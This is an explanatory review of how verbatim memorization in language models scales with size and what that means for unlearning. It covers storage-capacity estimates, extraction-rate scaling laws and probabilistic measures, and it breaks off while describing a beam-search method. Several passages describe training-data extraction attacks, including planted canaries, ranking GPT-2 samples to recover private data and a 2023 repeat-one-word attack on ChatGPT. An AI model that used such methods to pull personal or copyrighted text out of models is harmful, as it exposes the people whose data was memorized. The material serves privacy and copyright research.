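# How verbatim memorization scales with model size, and what that means for unlearning

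## What memorization, extraction and unlearning mean

A language model is a computer program that learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of writing, called its corpus. Most of what it learns is general, such as grammar, common facts and habits of style, but it also encodes some specific passages of the corpus. This is called verbatim memorization, and people can sometimes get such passages back word for word. Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of chosen training text from the model. Memorization and unlearning are central to privacy and copyright disputes, and both become practical problems as developers build larger models.

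### How a language model produces text

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of "Mary had a little", after which "lamb" should get a high probability and "the" a low one. A model's parameters are the numbers that determine these probabilities, and its size is how many parameters it has. Training adjusts the parameters a little at a time to make the tokens that actually came next in the corpus more probable.

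To generate text, software picks a next token using the model's probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so a given prompt always yields the same output. Sampling picks the token at random according to the probabilities, so the output can vary. Top-k sampling, a common variant, draws from only the k most likely tokens.

A model could do its training task perfectly by memorizing the next token after every stretch of text in its corpus, as *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) points out. But a corpus can be too large for a model to store all of it word for word. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) cites, for example, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens.

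### Copying a passage, knowing a fact, continuing a pattern

A language model can produce correct output without having memorized it verbatim. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, completes "My address is 1 Main Street, San Francisco CA" with 94107, a correct zip code for the city. It could have learned this fact from many differently worded web pages. GPT-2 also produced a random 36-character identifier that occurs in exactly one of its training documents. This is verbatim memorization, because knowledge of English or of the world doesn't help anyone guess a random string.

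A model can also work out some strings. In *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) give the sequence "23: 0xf1, 24: 0xf2, 25: 0xf3". A model that has learned to count can continue it perfectly even if the sequence never appeared in training. They call this reconstruction and distinguish it from recitation, the reproduction of passages that occur many times in the corpus, and recollection, which covers the remaining cases.

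Memorization can be hard to identify in practice. Morris and colleagues imagine a training example that contains the question "what is 2 to the power of 100?" and its 31-digit answer. A model that later outputs those digits may have stored them or may have done the arithmetic, and the output looks the same either way. The distinction depends on how guessable the string was without having seen it.

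### How researchers found the problem

Many people thought memorization was a symptom of overfitting, where a model does far better on its training text than on new text. Large language models had only a small gap between the two, so the risk of memorization seemed small.

*The Secret Sharer* tested for memorization by planting a secret in the training data. Carlini and colleagues added one sentence, "My social security number is 078-05-1120", to 5 megabytes of financial news. They trained a small model of about 600,000 parameters on this text to predict one character at a time, and stopped when its predictions on unseen text were best. When they prompted the model with the start of the sentence, including the first two to four digits of the number, it completed the rest, even with greedy decoding.

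They turned this into a measurement with planted random strings, which they called canaries. One canary was "The random number is 281265017". After training they could rank all one billion nine-digit numbers by the probability the model gave them, and see where the planted one stood. The score, exposure, is

exposure = log₂(number of possible canaries) − log₂(rank of the planted one).

With a billion candidates, exposure ranges from 0 to about 30, and a canary in the middle of the ranking scores 1. The planted number ranked first. Across many trained models, a search algorithm began to recover the canary once exposure passed roughly 30. When a model was trained on a twentieth of the data, exposure peaked when predictions on unseen text were best, which is evidence against the idea that memorization appears only late, when a model is trained too long.

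Planted strings are artificial, so the same team then used Enron Corporation emails that a US regulator had made public. They trained separate models on the mail of employees who had sent credit card or social security numbers. They extracted three of ten such numbers.

GPT-2 was a harder and more realistic target. It has 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes of web text from which OpenAI had already removed duplicate documents. Carlini and colleagues generated 600,000 samples and ranked them by several scores, most of which flag text that is unusually probable under GPT-2 compared with a baseline, such as a smaller model or a file compressor. They checked 1,800 candidates with OpenAI and found that 604 were verbatim training text, including names, phone numbers and chat logs. In the best of their 18 set-ups, 67% of the candidates were. They also recovered a 1,450-line source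 file by prompting GPT-2 further from one snippet.

The same work includes early evidence that larger models memorize more. One training document listed Reddit web addresses, some of them many times. The researchers gave three sizes of GPT-2 the common beginning of these addresses and drew 10,000 continuations from each. The largest model produced every address that occurred 33 times or more. The medium one, with about 340 million parameters, produced roughly half of them, and the smallest, with about 120 million, produced none. When the researchers supplied six more characters and searched harder, the smallest model produced one address, which occurred 359 times. This is thin evidence for a general rule, since it comes from one document, one kind of string and three models. But the three models had the same training data, so differences in data cannot explain the result.

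### What extraction proves, and what its failure leaves open

Extraction means getting a model to output specific training text, word for word or nearly so. Memorization is broader, because the parameters can contain text that nobody has found a way to extract. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) argue in *The Files are in the Computer* that extraction implies memorization, because output that was not in the prompt and is too long and specific to arise by chance must have come from the parameters.

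A model can repeat text from its prompt without having memorized it. Cooper and Grimmelmann gave ChatGPT a line from *Star Trek* and asked it to repeat the line. It did, but it did equally well with a parody they had just written. Researchers therefore usually split a training passage in two. They give the model only the first part, the prefix, and check whether it reproduces the second part, the suffix. Each part is typically 50 tokens long.

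*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) checks whether a model could pass the prefix test by chance, using books that cannot have been in the training data. (An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download.) One was a 2025 novel, tested on Llama models that Meta had trained earlier. Apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, none of about 62,000 passages had a suffix probability as high as 10⁻¹³ percent. That is far below the 0.1 percent required to count a passage as extracted, so coincidence is not a serious explanation for passages that meet that threshold.

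Morris and colleagues object that a language model's output does not necessarily prove memorization, because people can construct prompts that make it produce almost any string, and a good model can answer sums it has never seen. They are right about such prompts and sums, but the objection is much weaker when a model reproduces a long, distinctive passage of prose from only its opening and the same test on unseen books finds no such reproduction.

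Failing to extract a string is much weaker evidence about memorization than succeeding. Prompted with "3.14159", GPT-2 gave the first 25 digits of pi correctly under greedy decoding. Prompted with "pi is 3.14159", it gave the first 799. The model was the same both times, so testing only the first prompt would have underestimated what it had memorized. Greedy decoding from the start of the sentence would also have missed the nine-digit canary. Taken as a whole, the canary was the most likely of the billion possible numbers, but it began with 2 and the most likely first digit was 0. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, make the general point that a single greedy output can understate what a user would see by sampling repeatedly.

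Cooper and Grimmelmann describe a 2023 attack on ChatGPT by a team led from Google DeepMind. After prompting with prefixes failed, the team told the chatbot to repeat one word forever. After a while it stopped repeating the word and produced other text, some of it training data unrelated to the prompt. The team recovered more than ten thousand training examples for about $200. The training that turned the model into a chatbot had changed its behaviour but left the memorized text in place. Extraction results are therefore lower bounds on memorization.

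### What unlearning asks for

The forget set is the data someone wants removed, and the retain set is the rest, on which the model should behave as before. Deleting a passage from the corpus is easy, but a trained model has no separate entry to delete, because training on every passage adjusts the same parameters.

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) sets a strict standard, exact unlearning, which requires that training on data and then unlearning it yield the same distribution of models as never training on it. The standard compares distributions because training involves randomness, so two runs on the same data give different models. The straightforward way to meet it is to retrain from scratch on the retain set, which is often prohibitively expensive for today's largest models.

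Approximate unlearning changes the existing model so that it behaves roughly as if it had never seen the forget set. "Roughly" can have a precise meaning. In the definition that Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, use, for every set S of possible parameter values,

Pr[unlearned model in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retrained model in S] + ζ,

and the same inequality holds with the two models exchanged. Small values of ε and ζ mean that the two are hard to tell apart, and setting both to zero gives exact unlearning. Large language models seldom get this treatment. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, observe that the retrained model usually does not exist for comparison, and they state the goal more loosely: the model should no longer memorize the forget set and should preserve everything else.

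Exact unlearning of a book does not always stop a model from producing text that appears in it. Cooper and colleagues tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books, on a book that quotes the King James Bible. The model still completed the biblical passage, very probably because the Bible is all over the web. Exact unlearning of the book would therefore leave that passage extractable, which would disappoint a requester who wanted the words gone. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes removal, which concerns the influence of training data on the parameters, from suppression, which concerns the model's outputs. An output filter, for example, can suppress a passage that the parameters still encode.

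People request unlearning for different reasons. Individuals may want their personal details removed, and European data protection law gives them a right to erasure, though lawyers still dispute how far it applies to trained models. Rights holders object to the copying of their works. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, count more than one hundred pending lawsuits claiming that generative AI infringes copyright. Developers may also want to remove material themselves, such as a paper on designing novel viruses. They often want to remove a body of knowledge rather than a passage, and deleting one document may do little if the model can piece that knowledge together from others.

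### Three quantities that can move apart

How much a model memorizes can mean three things. The first is total storage in bits, which Morris and colleagues measure by compression. They count how many fewer bits it takes to encode the training data with the model's help, excluding the savings that general knowledge of the language would provide. The second is the extraction rate, the share of sampled training passages whose suffix the model reproduces from the prefix. The third is the extraction probability of a given passage, the chance that the model outputs the exact suffix when given the prefix and sampled normally. This equals the product of the probabilities of the suffix's tokens.

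This example uses invented round numbers to show how these differ. Suppose a corpus has one million passages, and each suffix takes 200 bits to write down for a reader who knows the language but has never seen the passage. Suppose also that a model stores 100 million bits about them.

| Where the stored bits lie | Total stored | Extraction rate | Extraction probability of one passage |
|---|---|---|---|
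| Evenly, 100 bits for each passage | 100 million bits | 0% | 2⁻¹⁰⁰, in effect never |
| 200 bits for each of 500,000 passages | 100 million bits | 50% | Near 1 for a stored passage |
| The same, after a million new passages join the corpus and the model stores none of them | 100 million bits | 25% | Still near 1 for a stored passage |

The total never changes, while the extraction rate rises from zero to a half and then falls to a quarter. The drop in the last row doesn't help anyone whose writing is stored in the model. Real models can also have a low overall rate and still have memorized nearly all of a particular work. Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, had memorized only about 0.6% of passages sampled from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books, but practically all of one book in it, George Orwell's *1984*.

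## Estimating how many bits a model can store

A model's storage capacity is the most information about its training data that it can hold. Researchers usually give it in bits per parameter so that they can compare models of different sizes. Capacity is easier than extraction to study in isolation, because researchers can control exactly how much information the training data contains.

### Counting bits by compression

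A language model can compress files. If it gives a string probability p, a method called arithmetic coding can write the string in about −log₂ p bits, and anyone with the same model can decode it. A string with probability 1/1,024 takes about 10 bits, and one that the model predicts with near certainty takes almost none. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) therefore treats prediction and compression as equivalent.

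To separate memorization from general knowledge of the language, Morris and colleagues compare the trained model with a reference model, which stands for that general knowledge. They define the unintended memorization of a passage x as

H(x | reference) − H(x | reference and trained model),

where H is the length of the shortest description of x for someone who already has the models named after the bar. No program can compute the shortest description in general, so they estimate the difference from the probabilities that the two models give:

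memorized bits ≈ log₂ max(p_trained(x), p_reference(x)) − log₂ p_reference(x).

The maximum is there because someone with both models would use whichever gave the shorter code. If the reference gives a phone number one chance in ten billion and the trained model gives it one in two, the trained model has memorized about 32 bits of it. The digits of 2^100 would score close to zero if the reference could do the arithmetic, even if the trained model had stored them. The score therefore depends on the reference, and a weak one makes ordinary competence look like memorization.

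### The 3.6-bit estimate

Random strings avoid the problem of choosing a reference. Morris and colleagues generated strings of 64 tokens, picking each token at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Encoding a token takes 11 bits, so a string takes 704, and knowing other strings can't reduce this. If a trained model can encode a string in fewer bits, the reduction must come from memorization.

They trained GPT-style models from scratch on larger and larger sets of these strings and added up the bits saved. When the set was small, a model saved nearly all 704 bits on every string, so the total rose in proportion to the number of strings. Eventually the total stopped rising, and adding more strings only spread the same number of bits over more of them. This plateau is the estimate of the model's capacity.

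Capacity rose roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. It averaged 3.51 bits per parameter for models trained in bfloat16, a format that uses 16 bits for each number, and 3.83 in float32, which uses 32. Doubling the precision added only about 9% to the capacity. The usual summary is 3.6 bits per parameter, and the 2026 conference version of the work, *How much can language models memorize?*, keeps that figure.

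The project trained hundreds of models, and its abstract gives their range as 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters. But it measured capacity on models of about 100,000 to 20 million parameters, and used the largest models to test a formula for membership inference, which means judging from a model whether a passage was in its training data. Applying the estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter to a model with 8 billion parameters is therefore an extrapolation to 400 times the size of the largest model measured. The estimate is also a lower bound in one respect, since training may not find the parameter values that would store the most.

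### What happens with real text

Real text has patterns, so a model can reduce the bits needed to encode it either by storing particular passages or by learning patterns that many passages share. Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with web text, using a large model trained on the full data distribution as the reference. On small datasets, the models mostly stored passages, as they had with random strings, until they reached capacity. With still more text, unintended memorization fell and predictions on unseen text improved, probably because learning a shared pattern saves bits on many passages at once and so uses limited capacity better than storing a single passage.

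The remaining memorization was uneven. The most memorized passages tended to contain rare words, and many were in languages other than English. Such passages are hard to predict from the rest of the dataset.

In practice, large models may store far less information than they could. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, measured how short a description can be and still be enough to rebuild a model that performs about as well as a trained one. A student model generates candidate training text, a teacher model trained on real data selects which candidates the student will train on, and the description records only the selections. For language models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the description is about 1 bit per parameter, and this falls as the models grow. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) uses a different compression method and also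 finds that the information in a model grows more slowly than its training dataset.

Although these results count general knowledge as well as memorized text, they don't quite put a tighter limit on memorization than 3.6 bits does. The student only has to predict about as well as the teacher on average, and a few passages that the teacher has stored word for word make little difference to that average, so a student could lack them and still count as a good copy.

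### Why other experiments give lower figures

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much factual knowledge a model can store. They invented up to 20 million people, gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and wrote short biographies from these details. One person's attributes come to about 47.6 bits. They trained GPT-2-style models of 1 million to 500 million parameters on the biographies, then used how well each model predicted the names and attributes to calculate at least how many bits it had stored. When training presented each fact 1,000 times, the best models stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. With 100 presentations, the peak was about 1 bit per parameter.

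This estimate counts the facts a model stores and excludes their wording. Most of the biographies used varied sentence templates. When the researchers instead gave each person a single fixed biography, capacity for facts fell slightly, which they attribute to the model using some of its capacity to store sentence structure.

Two experiments from 2026 used random data, as Morris and colleagues did, but got much lower figures. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained models with about 5,500 to 21,000 parameters to memorize a random label for each random four-token input. They adapted the method of Morris and colleagues and found 0.785 bits per parameter. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, trained models on 100,000 random strings of 100 bits each, some of which appeared far more often than others.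 They found about 0.5 bits per parameter for one-layer models and 1 for twelve-layer models.

| Work | Data | What counts as stored | Times the model saw each item | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random 64-token strings | Every bit saved, including on partly learned strings | About 20,000 or more when capacity is just full | 3.5 to 3.8 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies | Bits in names and attributes | 1,000 | About 2 |
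| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies | Bits in names and attributes | 100 | About 1 |
| Song and Ye | Random labels | Bits saved on the labels | At most 5,000 | About 0.8 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Random 100-bit strings | 100 bits for each string predicted with 90% accuracy | From under 50 to over a million | 0.5 to 1 |

Allen-Zhu and Li varied only the number of presentations, so their results show clearly that training length affects how many bits a model stores. Training length probably also explains part of the gap between the estimates of Nguyen and colleagues and those of Morris and colleagues. In Nguyen and colleagues' twelve-layer runs, the rarest string would have come up only about 40 times. Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps on 2,048 strings at a time, so even for their largest models, each string came up about 20,000 times at the dataset size that just filled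 the model.

The estimate also depends on what counts as storing a string. Morris and colleagues give partial credit, so a half-learned string adds to the total. Nguyen and colleagues count a string as fully stored once the model predicts 90% of its bits correctly, and otherwise count nothing. This rule can overcount or undercount. Correcting a 100-bit string with 10 wrong bits in unknown places takes about 47 bits, so counting all 100 overstates what the model stored, while the rule leaves out what the model stored about strings just below the threshold. Nguyen and colleagues say that the exact figure may depend on the threshold, the optimizer and how often each string appears.

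Song and Ye chose their settings for a different purpose, to study how small models come to generalize. They used strong weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Both tend to make it harder for a model to store arbitrary data. They also stopped training once the loss had failed to improve for 100 passes through the data. They describe their maxima as amounts their models stored, not as an upper limit for the architecture.

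Nobody has varied all these conditions in one experiment, so we don't know how much of the range from 0.5 to 3.8 each one explains. The higher figures better indicate how much parameters can store under favourable conditions. For a passage that a model sees a few times in ordinary training, even the lower figures may be too high.

### Why capacity still grows in proportion to size

All four projects find that capacity grows roughly linearly with the number of parameters. A straight line accounts for 99.9% of the variation in Song and Ye's data. Lu and colleagues (2024) also found linear growth for facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites their estimate that memorizing all of Wikidata, a large public database of facts, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

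A model's capacity can't grow faster than linearly with its number of parameters. If each parameter has 16 bits, the model can be in at most 2 to the power of (16 × number of parameters) different states, so it can't store more than 16 bits per parameter. The experiments show that ordinary training reaches a fairly steady fraction of this limit. Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding trained parameters to 8 bits did not reduce capacity, so a large part of each 16-bit number is unnecessary for storing facts. Rounding to 4 bits reduced capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter.

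A result from October 2026 seems to contradict linear growth. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, looked for the smallest transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, that could memorize N random facts without an error. Each fact linked a subject and a relation to an object, as in "Paris, capital of, France". They tuned the training settings extensively and allowed up to 40,000 presentations of each fact. For one-layer models, the width they needed (how many numbers represent each token) grew only with the logarithm of N:

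width ≈ 2.756 × ln(N + 80.6) − 10.09.

A width of 19 was enough for 49,920 facts. At that width, most of the network had only 4,617 parameters, which works out to about 152 bits per parameter.

That count leaves out the embedding table, which holds a row of parameters for every token in the vocabulary. In this experiment every subject had its own token, so the table grew with the number of facts and eventually held 99% of all parameters. When Basareh and colleagues included it, they got 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for every dataset of 1,560 facts or more. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) shows how such storage can work. In their construction, each subject's row contains the answers to all the questions about that subject, and the rest of the network only selects the right one.

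Basareh and colleagues also varied the number of subjects while keeping the number of facts at 9,216. With 9,216 subjects and one relation, a width of 6 was enough. With 96 subjects and 96 relations, the table had far fewer rows and the width had to rise to 45. Their figures work out to about 2.2 bits per parameter in one case and 1.8 in the other, counting all parameters. The facts had moved from the table into the rest of the network, but the total parameters needed per bit changed little.

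The team attributes earlier reports of linear growth to short training and limited tuning. In their ablation, tuning only the learning rate and batch size made the necessary width grow much faster. Although the logarithmic law describes width, their total parameter count grows almost linearly with dataset size once the dataset is large enough. The constant may still depend on the architecture, since a version of OLMo-3, a newer design, memorized 6,240 facts at a width of 6, while the GPT-2 design needed a width of about 14.

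Two theoretical results on how many parameters memorization requires look inconsistent. *Analyzing the Power of Chain of Thought through Memorization Capabilities* (2025) proves that memorizing some sets of N strings requires a number of parameters roughly proportional to N. Kajitsuka and Sato (2025), cited by Basareh and colleagues, prove that close to √N parameters can be enough to label N inputs correctly. But N random yes-or-no labels contain N bits, so each of those parameters would have to store about √N bits, which real parameters can't do for large N because their precision is fixed.

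### From bits per parameter to bits per token

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can store 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Spread evenly over a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, that is about 0.002 bits per token. If a typical token takes 4 bits to encode using knowledge of the language, the corpus contains about 60 trillion bits, and the model can store about 1/2,000 of them.

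The same capacity would hold 48,000 novels, assuming that each novel has 600,000 characters and that each character takes 1 bit to encode, given a good knowledge of English. At 2 bits per character, it would hold 24,000. Both totals assume that the model stores only novels, but any useful language model also stores other information.

Whether a larger model has more room for each token depends on how much text its developers train it on. A rule of thumb for spending a training budget efficiently is 20 tokens per parameter. Under that rule, the corpus grows in proportion to the model's capacity, so capacity stays at 3.6 ÷ 20 = 0.18 bits per token.

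| Parameters | Training tokens | Capacity at 3.6 bits per parameter | Capacity per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 3.6 billion bits | 0.18 bits |
| 8 billion | 160 billion | 28.8 billion bits | 0.18 bits |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 252 billion bits | 0.18 bits |
| 8 billion | 15 trillion | 28.8 billion bits | 0.002 bits |
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 252 billion bits | 0.017 bits |

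With the corpus fixed at 15 trillion tokens, the larger model has almost nine times as much storage capacity per token. A developer who enlarges the model and the corpus together does not get this increase in capacity per token, although the total number of bits the model can store still grows.

### What capacity can limit

Capacity limits how much distinct text a model can contain. An 8-billion-parameter model can't hold a word-for-word copy of most of a 15-trillion-token corpus, however it is trained. Capacity doesn't directly limit the extraction rate, because a passage that occurs a thousand times in the corpus can turn up a thousand times in a sample, even though the model needs to store it only once.

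The limit is too loose to be useful for any one passage. A 50-token suffix takes about 200 bits, less than a hundred-millionth of such a model's capacity, so the model always has room for it. But a model with spare capacity won't necessarily use it. Song and Ye trained small models on modular division, which uses only the whole numbers below a chosen prime and wraps around like the hours on a clock. Some models learned the general rule straight away, even though their estimated capacity was more than enough to store every answer in the training data. Song and Ye argue that models of that size learn the rule sooner than they can memorize the answers.

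What a model stores also depends on the rest of its training data. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed their biographies with seven times as many tokens of junk text. With 100 presentations of each fact, models with the same number of parameters stored about a twentieth as much of the useful knowledge as they did without the junk. Adding a special token at the start of every useful biography reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2.

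We also can't assume that a small model hasn't memorized a particular book. A model with 10 million parameters is well within the range that Morris and colleagues measured. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 60 novels, again assuming 600,000 bits per novel.

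## Measuring how much training text models of different sizes reproduce

A model's capacity limits how much it could store, while extraction tests measure how much of its training text it reproduces. Within a model family, larger models reproduce more, but how much more depends heavily on which passages researchers sample and what they count as a match.

### The standard test

Researchers sample 100-token passages from the training data, prompt the model with the first 50 tokens of each and generate 50 more with greedy decoding. A passage counts as extracted only if all 50 generated tokens match the rest of the passage. This test is strict, because 50 tokens is longer than a typical English sentence. Some researchers use a 32-token prompt and a 32-token continuation instead.

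Testing a whole corpus this way takes too much computing time. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) estimated that running a model with 6 billion parameters over 800 gigabytes of text would take more than 30 years on one graphics processor, so they tested samples instead.

### The log-linear law

"Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models" (ICLR 2023) is the source of the common claim that memorization grows with the logarithm of model size. The experiments used GPT-Neo, a family of open-weight models with 125 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion and 6 billion parameters. All four were trained on the Pile, a public 825-gigabyte collection of books, web pages, code and other text.

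A simple random sample of 50,000 passages would have contained very little heavily duplicated text. The team therefore built a second sample by grouping passages by how often each occurs in the Pile and drawing 1,000 from each group, for example 1,000 that occur 6 to 8 times and 1,000 that occur 724 to 861 times. They did this for passages of various lengths up to 500 tokens, always using the last 50 tokens as the suffix, and collected about 500,000 passages in total.

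On this sample, the extraction rate rose by 19 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters:

extraction rate ≈ constant + 19 points × log₁₀(number of parameters).

Doubling a model's size therefore adds about 6 points. The line accounts for 99.8% of the variation, but it was fitted to only four models.

Larger models also predict unseen text better, so they might just guess more suffixes correctly. To check, the team gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models of similar sizes, trained on different web text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model, and its rate did not grow with size. GPT-2's correct completions were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases. This is good evidence that the trend in GPT-Neo comes from training on the text.

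Carlini and colleagues found two more log-linear relations. The extraction rate rose with the logarithm of the number of copies of a passage, between 2 and 900, though they plot this relation without stating its slope. The rate also rose with the logarithm of the prompt's length. The largest model reproduced 33% of suffixes after a 50-token prompt and 65% after a 450-token prompt, or about 10 percentage points per doubling of prompt length. Both figures come from the same model, so a short prompt leaves a lot of memorized text undetected.

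The slope of 19 points per tenfold increase in model size comes from a sample full of duplicated text. In a uniform random sample, with prompts of 950 tokens, the rate rose from 4% for the smallest model to 7% for the largest, which is less than 2 points per tenfold increase. The steeper line also can't continue indefinitely, because starting from 40% at 1.3 billion parameters, it would reach 100% at about 1.9 trillion.

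Two further checks suggest that the test undercounts. Beam search, which looks for the most probable whole suffix instead of the most probable next token, raised the rate by a little under 2 percentage points on average. Counting outputs that appear anywhere in the Pile, instead of only the true suffix, roughly doubled the number of matches for passages with 100 copies.

### Other model families

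Memorization also increased with model size in T5 and OPT, but at much lower levels. T5 models learned to fill in missing tokens instead of continuing a text. One with 3 billion parameters filled in every gap correctly for 3.5% of passages with 100 copies, while a GPT-Neo model with 2.7 billion parameters reproduced 53.6% of such passages. Memorization in T5 also did not increase consistently with the number of copies. T5 did better on passages with 138 to 158 copies than on those with 159 to 196, because many passages in the less duplicated group were mostly blank space.

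OPT's training data overlapped with the Pile, but its developers also added new sources and removed duplicates. Even the OPT model with 66 billion parameters reproduced less of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model. Carlini and colleagues could not tell whether careful curation or the difference in data was responsible.

In a larger comparison, *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, Chen, Han and Miyao (2026) tested 20 models from six families whose training data is public. Within families, the extraction rate again rose steadily with size, but between families it differed by up to a factor of 100. StarCoder, which learned only from code, had the highest rate at nearly 10%, and the first generation of OLMo had the lowest. OLMo 3 had a lower rate than OLMo 2 at the same sizes, which Chen and colleagues attribute to its larger corpus, an instance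 of dilution. We therefore can't infer much about a model's extraction rate from its size alone.

Chen and colleagues also call their trend log-linear, but they plot the rate on a logarithmic scale. A straight line on their plot means that each tenfold increase in model size multiplies the rate by a constant factor, whereas in the GPT-Neo result it adds a constant number of percentage points. The two trends look similar over a small range of sizes but diverge over a large one.

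The kind of text that models memorize also changes with model size. In the Pythia family, free prose made up 5.5% of what a 1-billion-parameter model memorized and 8.6% of what a 12-billion-parameter model memorized. In the OpenLLaMA family, the share of free prose rose from 21.9% at 3 billion parameters to 28.1% at 13 billion. Code and other highly structured text still made up most of the memorized text in both families.

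### From yes or no to a probability

Many products sample their output instead of decoding greedily, so a prompt can produce a memorized passage on one try and something else on the next. Hayes and colleagues, in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, therefore measure the extraction probability P, the chance that a prompt produces the passage's 50-token suffix on a single try. They compute P without generating any text, by running the model once over the whole passage to get a next-token probability at every position and multiplying the 50 that belong to the suffix. The chance that the suffix appears at least once in n tries is then 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ.

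Greedy decoding can miss training text that a model could reproduce under sampling. In one example, Pythia 12B was given a 50-token prefix from its training data. It ranked the correct token first for each of the next 36 tokens, but ranked the correct 37th token second. Greedy decoding took the wrong token there and never returned to the original text. If it had taken the correct one, it would have reproduced the rest, because the model ranked every remaining token first. The whole suffix had a probability of 16.2%, so sampling would produce it about once in six tries.

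The product of 50 probabilities is very sensitive to each one. For simplicity, the table assumes that every token in the suffix has the same probability.

| Probability of each token | Probability of the 50-token suffix | Tries for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.0014% | About 210,000 |
| 0.87 | 0.09% | About 3,200 |
| 0.90 | 0.5% | About 580 |
| 0.95 | 7.7% | 38 |
| 0.98 | 36% | 7 |
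| 0.99 | 61% | 4 |

Raising each token's probability from 0.90 to 0.98 makes the suffix about 70 times as likely. If a larger model predicts each token of a passage slightly better, the passage can go from almost never appearing to appearing once every few tries. The average over many passages can still rise smoothly, since different passages become extractable at different model sizes.

The table also shows why greedy decoding can exaggerate the risk. If every token in the suffix has a probability of 0.90, greedy decoding always reproduces the suffix, because each token is the most likely choice. Sampling would reproduce it only about once in 200 tries.

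Hayes and colleagues compared the two tests on 10,000 Enron emails from Pythia's training data. Greedy decoding extracted 0.76% of the emails from the 1-billion-parameter model, 1.3% from the 2.8-billion model and 3.07% from the 12-billion model. Sampling repeatedly until the rate stopped rising extracted 9.04% from the 2.8-billion model and 16.07% from the 12-billion model.

They conclude that greedy decoding underestimates extraction more for larger models. The gap does grow in percentage points, from about 8 for the smaller model to 13 for the larger. But the underestimate shrinks as a ratio, from a factor of about seven to about five, so greedy decoding overstates the relative growth in extraction between these two models.

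Larger models also need fewer samples per passage to exceed their greedy rate. When a passage counted only if it had at least a 90% chance of appearing in the samples, Pythia 12B needed 40 samples and Pythia 1B needed 150. The choice of test can also change which model has the higher rate. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, but GPT-Neo 1.3B had a higher rate under sampling, regardless of the number of samples.

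With enough tries, a model might also produce a passage by luck. The team checked this using emails from another collection, which Pythia had not seen. In 500,000 tries, 0.3% of these emails had a 90% chance of appearing at least once, compared with 4.4% of the training emails. Later work usually requires at least a 0.1% chance of producing the passage on a single try, a threshold that Cooper and colleagues checked against unseen books in 2025.

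### Counting near matches

Both tests still require every token to match, so they miss an output that differs only in a space or a comma. A reader would hardly notice such a change, and it matters little to someone whose private details appear in the output. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, count a suffix as a near match if its edit distance from the original is at most 5, meaning that inserting, deleting or replacing at most 5 tokens would turn one text into the other.

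The probability of a near match is the sum of the probabilities of all suffixes that qualify, and there are far too many to check. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion 50-token suffixes differ from the original by at most two replacements.

The alternative, sampling, is slow when near matches are rare. If near matches have a total probability of 1%, it takes about 300 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. At 0.1%, the team estimates that a reliable measurement needs about 100,000 samples. That many would contain about 100 near matches, enough to estimate the probability to within roughly 10%.

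Their solution is a form of beam search, which follows several continuations at once:

1. Start from the prefix and extend it with each of the 40 most likely next tokens.
2. Keep the 20 most probable continuations.
3. Extend each of these with its 40 most likely next tokens, and again keep the best 20.
4. At the 50th token, keep all 800 results, discard those more than 5 edits from the original, and add up the probabilities of the rest.

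The sum is a lower bound because the search computes the exact probability of every suffix it finds, and any suffixes it misses could only increase the total. The search takes about as much compute as drawing 20 samples.

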